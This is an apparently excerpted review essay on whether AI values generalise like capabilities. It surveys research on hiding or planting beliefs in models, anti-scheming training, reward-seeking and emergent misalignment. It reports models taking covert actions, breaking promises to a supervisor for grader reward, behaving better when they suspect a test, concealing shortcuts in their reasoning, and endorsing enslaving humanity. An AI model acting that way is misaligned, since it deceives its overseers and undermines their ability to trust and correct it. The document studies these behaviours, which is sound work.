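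Timing is also a problem, because an AI can't endorse honesty on reflection until it can reflect and understands people well, and those abilities are part of what makes it dangerous. Byrnes answered that a less developed AI would be easier to contain, and that its unexamined habits might keep it behaving well for a while. His critic doubted that developers could control the order in which the abilities appeared. People do sometimes come to endorse what began as training, which supports Byrnes. His own example was less encouraging, because everyone finds ice cream rewarding, but some people embrace the craving while others spend years fighting it.

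### What "generalises further" means

In 2024 Beren Millidge reversed the 2022 slogan in a post called *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. As Byrnes summarises the case, which Pope also makes, people generally find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he doesn't want one made. On this view, if developers can give an AI human preferences, those preferences will already cover many things that nobody can yet do. Where they don't, the AI can ask or act cautiously.

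Millidge compares how much people can judge with how much anyone can do. Yudkowsky and Soares asked what happens to a particular AI when it moves beyond its training, and they expected its skills to keep working while its aims diverged from those its makers intended. Both claims can be true of the same system, because an AI might correctly predict what its makers would approve of in every new situation and still not care about their approval.

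People's judgment is also limited by what the AI tells them. Anyone can object to a plague that is labelled as one, but a proposed drug is much harder to judge when its description leaves out a side effect. If people approve the drug based on that description, the AI learns little about what the patient wants. Millidge's argument therefore works best when the AI is already honest about the choices it offers.

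Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends largely on how closely people supervise the AI. If people take part in each step, they can form opinions about new options as the options appear. He expects developers will eventually build AIs that generate, select and accumulate ideas without human involvement, and such an AI may soon face choices that nobody has considered. He leaves open whether a desire to be helpful would survive this, calling it "neither fine-by-default nor doomed".

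He adds that following human preferences may not be enough. Governments choose to fund research on dangerous viruses despite the risk of a catastrophic leak, even though they could stop. An AI that did what people wanted would help them. To try to talk them out of it, the AI would need some other source of good judgement, which Millidge's argument doesn't supply.

A reader of the review answered that progress would be gradual enough for developers to correct each model's faults before building the next. The reader cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for training rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy, so doubling the accuracy takes about a million times the computing power. Byrnes replied that he had a different kind of progress in mind. He gave the example of people, who have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons by learning things for themselves,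 with much the same brains as they had 100,000 years ago.

Byrnes thought that by January 2025 AI could already learn mathematics for itself, because a program called Lean can check with certainty whether a formal proof is correct. Law, economics and military strategy have no comparable checker, so an AI would need what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is coherent. People improve this sense with practice, even when nobody can give them the answer. Progress in mathematics is therefore only weak evidence that an AI can judge its own ideas in fields without such a checker.

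A pessimist writing in 2026 gave a plainer account of why skills might hold up better than aims. If an AI has picked up the false rule that answers involving logarithms usually start with a 2, sooner or later its code will fail or its model bridge will behave absurdly, and it will trace the mistake. If human raters have accidentally taught it to value making people dependent on it, as well as being kind, it may notice this about itself, but the desire won't cause that kind of failure, and whether the AI keeps it depends on its other desires.

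The same writer conceded that an AI could want to have the values its trainers intended. It would then treat an unintended desire as a mistake, and could ask people about it, much as Millidge suggests. Developers would have a smaller task, because they would need to instil one desire firmly instead of getting every value right. But they would have to do this before they could trust the AI's own reflection to correct its other values. The debate between Byrnes and his critics about honesty had ended with the same problem.

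Some evidence suggests that good behaviour can be shallow. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape models' alignment by training them on documents chosen for that purpose. The documents affected behaviour on tests close to the training material, but on more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on aligned documents scored about the same as models trained on misaligned ones. OpenAI calls these early negative results and hopes that other versions of the method will carry over better. Since the misaligned documents also had less effect on the realistic tests, the experiment shows that the training method was weak, not that models tend to drift towards bad goals.

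## Experiments on hiding facts from models and on restraining them

Several experiments published since 2024 are relevant to two of Soares's options, keeping an AI from noticing a fact and keeping it from using one. None of the researchers set out to test the claims in his post, and most worked with models far weaker than the AI he worries about.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to Soares's flat-Earth example. It tested whether a language model could recover a fact that developers had censored from its training data if hints remained scattered through other documents. The researchers gave five famous cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 km away. No single statement identifies the city. A distance from Sydney,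 for example, only places it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney, but circles around three known cities usually meet at one point. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without having seen such questions in training and without writing out any reasoning.

When the researchers instead put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, the model essentially failed, so it had probably combined the hints during training, where nobody could observe the process. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared. These results support Soares's remark that truths are tangled together, but the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and with more complicated facts. The model had also already learned about Paris, so it only had to identify the city behind the code name, and it had thousands of clues.

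### Planting a false belief

Soares imagined training an AI on flat-Earth writings. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 24 false claims. In their most successful method, synthetic document finetuning, one AI writes news articles, textbook passages and other documents that take a claim for granted, and the researchers train another AI on them. They mostly trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, using 40,000 such documents per claim mixed with as many ordinary web pages. They counted a claim as deeply believed if the model used it in related tasks, stuck to it when challenged, and represented it internally much as it represents true statements.

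Most of the planted claims held up surprisingly well. For example, the researchers trained a model to think that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. On tasks like these, the models usually relied on the planted claim. Telling them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles weakened the belief only slightly. When a second AI pointed out contradictions over four turns of debate, the models often argued back with details from the planted documents. Extra time to think made little difference, and larger models held the beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones.

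The claims that failed were mostly those that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify the law as wrong when asked to criticise a text that relied on it. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate planted falsehoods from truths using a smaller model's internal activity. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

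Soares looks too pessimistic about small and plausible lies. One of the planted claims was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022. Very little else depends on this, so a model could be wrong about it indefinitely without running into trouble. But the experiments also show that planting a lie can take a lot of work. For each claim, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including its consequences. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, they have to decide whether the year is still the same length. Training on many different documents spread a belief to related subjects much better than training on paraphrases of the same few paragraphs. In Soares's terms, the researchers sustained the lie by supplying the neighbouring lies in advance.

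The experiments also challenged the models only in words, never with real results such as a burned cake. An AI that carries out its own plans would get results that don't depend on what it has read. The fact Soares cares most about, that deception can work, is also hard to deny. The false claim "Deceiving people never works" is closer to the inverse cube law than to the golfer's career, because history and fiction are full of lies that succeeded.

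In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that small models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, even on subjects far from that fact. They measured this ability by taking the average probability a model gave to 24 real things being real and subtracting the average it gave to 24 fictional things being real.

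This looks like the contagion Soares described, but the training method may have contributed more to it than the falsehood did. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a model on thousands of false facts. They stated each one in the prompt above its document and mixed in some true facts and ordinary instructions. That model kept most of its sense of what was real. It also learned to accept new claims placed in its prompt, and treated them as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9% before training. Under pressure, it gave up these claims more easily than models trained on a single claim in the usual way gave up theirs.

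### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers can also leave a fact out of the training data, which is the most direct way to keep a model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. They were worried about people misusing open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The stricter of their two filters removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. The resulting models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable strengths of a network's connections. They did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests, but no better than chance on one of two tests of the missing subject.

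The researchers retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the missing subject, and the models still resisted learning it. They resisted for up to 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred. Retraining on harmless text about other subjects quickly undid one of the added safeguards but restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models. So this knowledge was not entangled enough with other subjects for the models to recover it from that text.

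The gap mattered much less when filtered models were given a passage that contained the answer, and they performed well. They lacked the facts but still had the general skills to use them, much as Soares's AI has trigonometry and a map and needs only the shadows. An AI that searches the web or runs its own experiments is likely to come across the missing facts.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing biology with false biology. They had an AI rewrite a separate collection of about 24,000 documents on the missing subject to make them wrong, but training on the rewritten documents often raised the models' scores on that subject. The researchers suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well, and that documents rewritten one at a time didn't give the models a coherent false belief. Slocum's documents, by contrast, all described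 the same false world.

Soares expects a more capable AI to find another path to a hidden fact, so it matters whether filtering becomes less effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that it becomes more effective, at least in small models. They removed medicine from the training data, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to leave the rest of biology intact. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed medical words and phrases wherever these appeared, it did no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

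The difference suggests how much a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned some French from occasional phrases in English documents. Their filtered models also kept improving at medicine as they grew, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. This slower improvement goes against Soares's expectation, but models this small can do little of the reasoning that he thinks would make up for the missing information.

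The gaps may be easier to close than the *Deep Ignorance* result suggests. In *DETER* (2026), another experiment with medicine, the largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one on medical text after retraining on only about 100,000 tokens. It needed about 2.1 million tokens if the developers had also trained it against the subject. *DETER* and *Deep Ignorance* used different models and measures, so their figures don't directly contradict each other. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also questions whether the missing information alone explains why the *Deep Ignorance* models relearned so slowly.

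O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge. This distinction is more important for Soares's main example, the usefulness of deception. A model can learn that deception is useful from any story in which somebody lies and gets away with it, so a filter would have to remove much of the world's news, history and fiction.

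### Restraining a model that knows

If developers can't hide from a model that deception is useful, they can still try to stop it from deceiving. Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested one method in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. They gave OpenAI models written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, and trained them to reason about the principles before acting. They then tested the models on tasks very different from the training tasks. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

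This result is much better than a reader of *Truth and Advantage* might expect, and it came from the kind of trained restraint that Soares distrusts. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. The researchers found that this suspicion reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models suspected a test, and it is hard to say how much would remain if they were sure there wasn't one.

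*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, looks for the motive behind good behaviour. In training, an automatic grader scores what the model does, and a model that seeks a high score usually behaves like one that does what the developers want. To tell these motives apart, the researchers used planted documents like Slocum's. They taught one copy of a model that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The first copy should be the less honest of the two if the model follows its grader, and the more honest if it follows the leadership.

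They had to plant both preferences because a model given only one tended to attribute it to the other party too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European Union law preferred a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. This is another small example of how hard it is to change one belief without changing related ones.

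Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 to 78 percentage points.

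A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also planted beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones, but their choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. So the later versions had not just become more responsive to whatever they read about anyone's wishes.

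The late model behaves much as Soares would predict. Breaking the promise gets the task done, and the model uses that advantage when it believes the grader will reward it. But as the 9% shows, the same model usually keeps its word when it believes honesty will score well. In effect, the developers have made deception useless to it, which is the option Soares considers as hard as alignment itself, but only while the model believes its grader rewards honesty.

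The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Planting the beliefs required further training, which may have changed the models in other ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the same effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in such training make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model and the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Differences in the variety of training might explain why o3 showed the effect and Olmo 3 did not, but that is a guess.

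Training can also change what a model writes more than what it does. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for shortcuts, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, made the model mention its shortcuts less often, but Google did not show that the model took fewer of them. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model could call an act harmful when asked about it and still carry it out.

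### How far values spread

Some evidence suggests that good values can spread beyond the situations used to teach them, as Millidge hopes. OpenAI found in 2026 that rewarding a model in realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction also improved its results on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

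Bad values can spread at least as dramatically. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The examples had nothing to do with ethics or politics, yet on a selected set of open questions unrelated to coding, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humanity. The effect differs from removing a model's restraints because a model trained this way can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in reviewing this work.

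These results count against any simple claim that skills generalise and values don't. They offer developers little comfort, though, because nobody would have chosen to teach the values that spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict where it would be worst. When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broader misalignment did not appear. The code was still insecure, so the model had apparently learned less from the code than from what supplying it without warning implied about the assistant.
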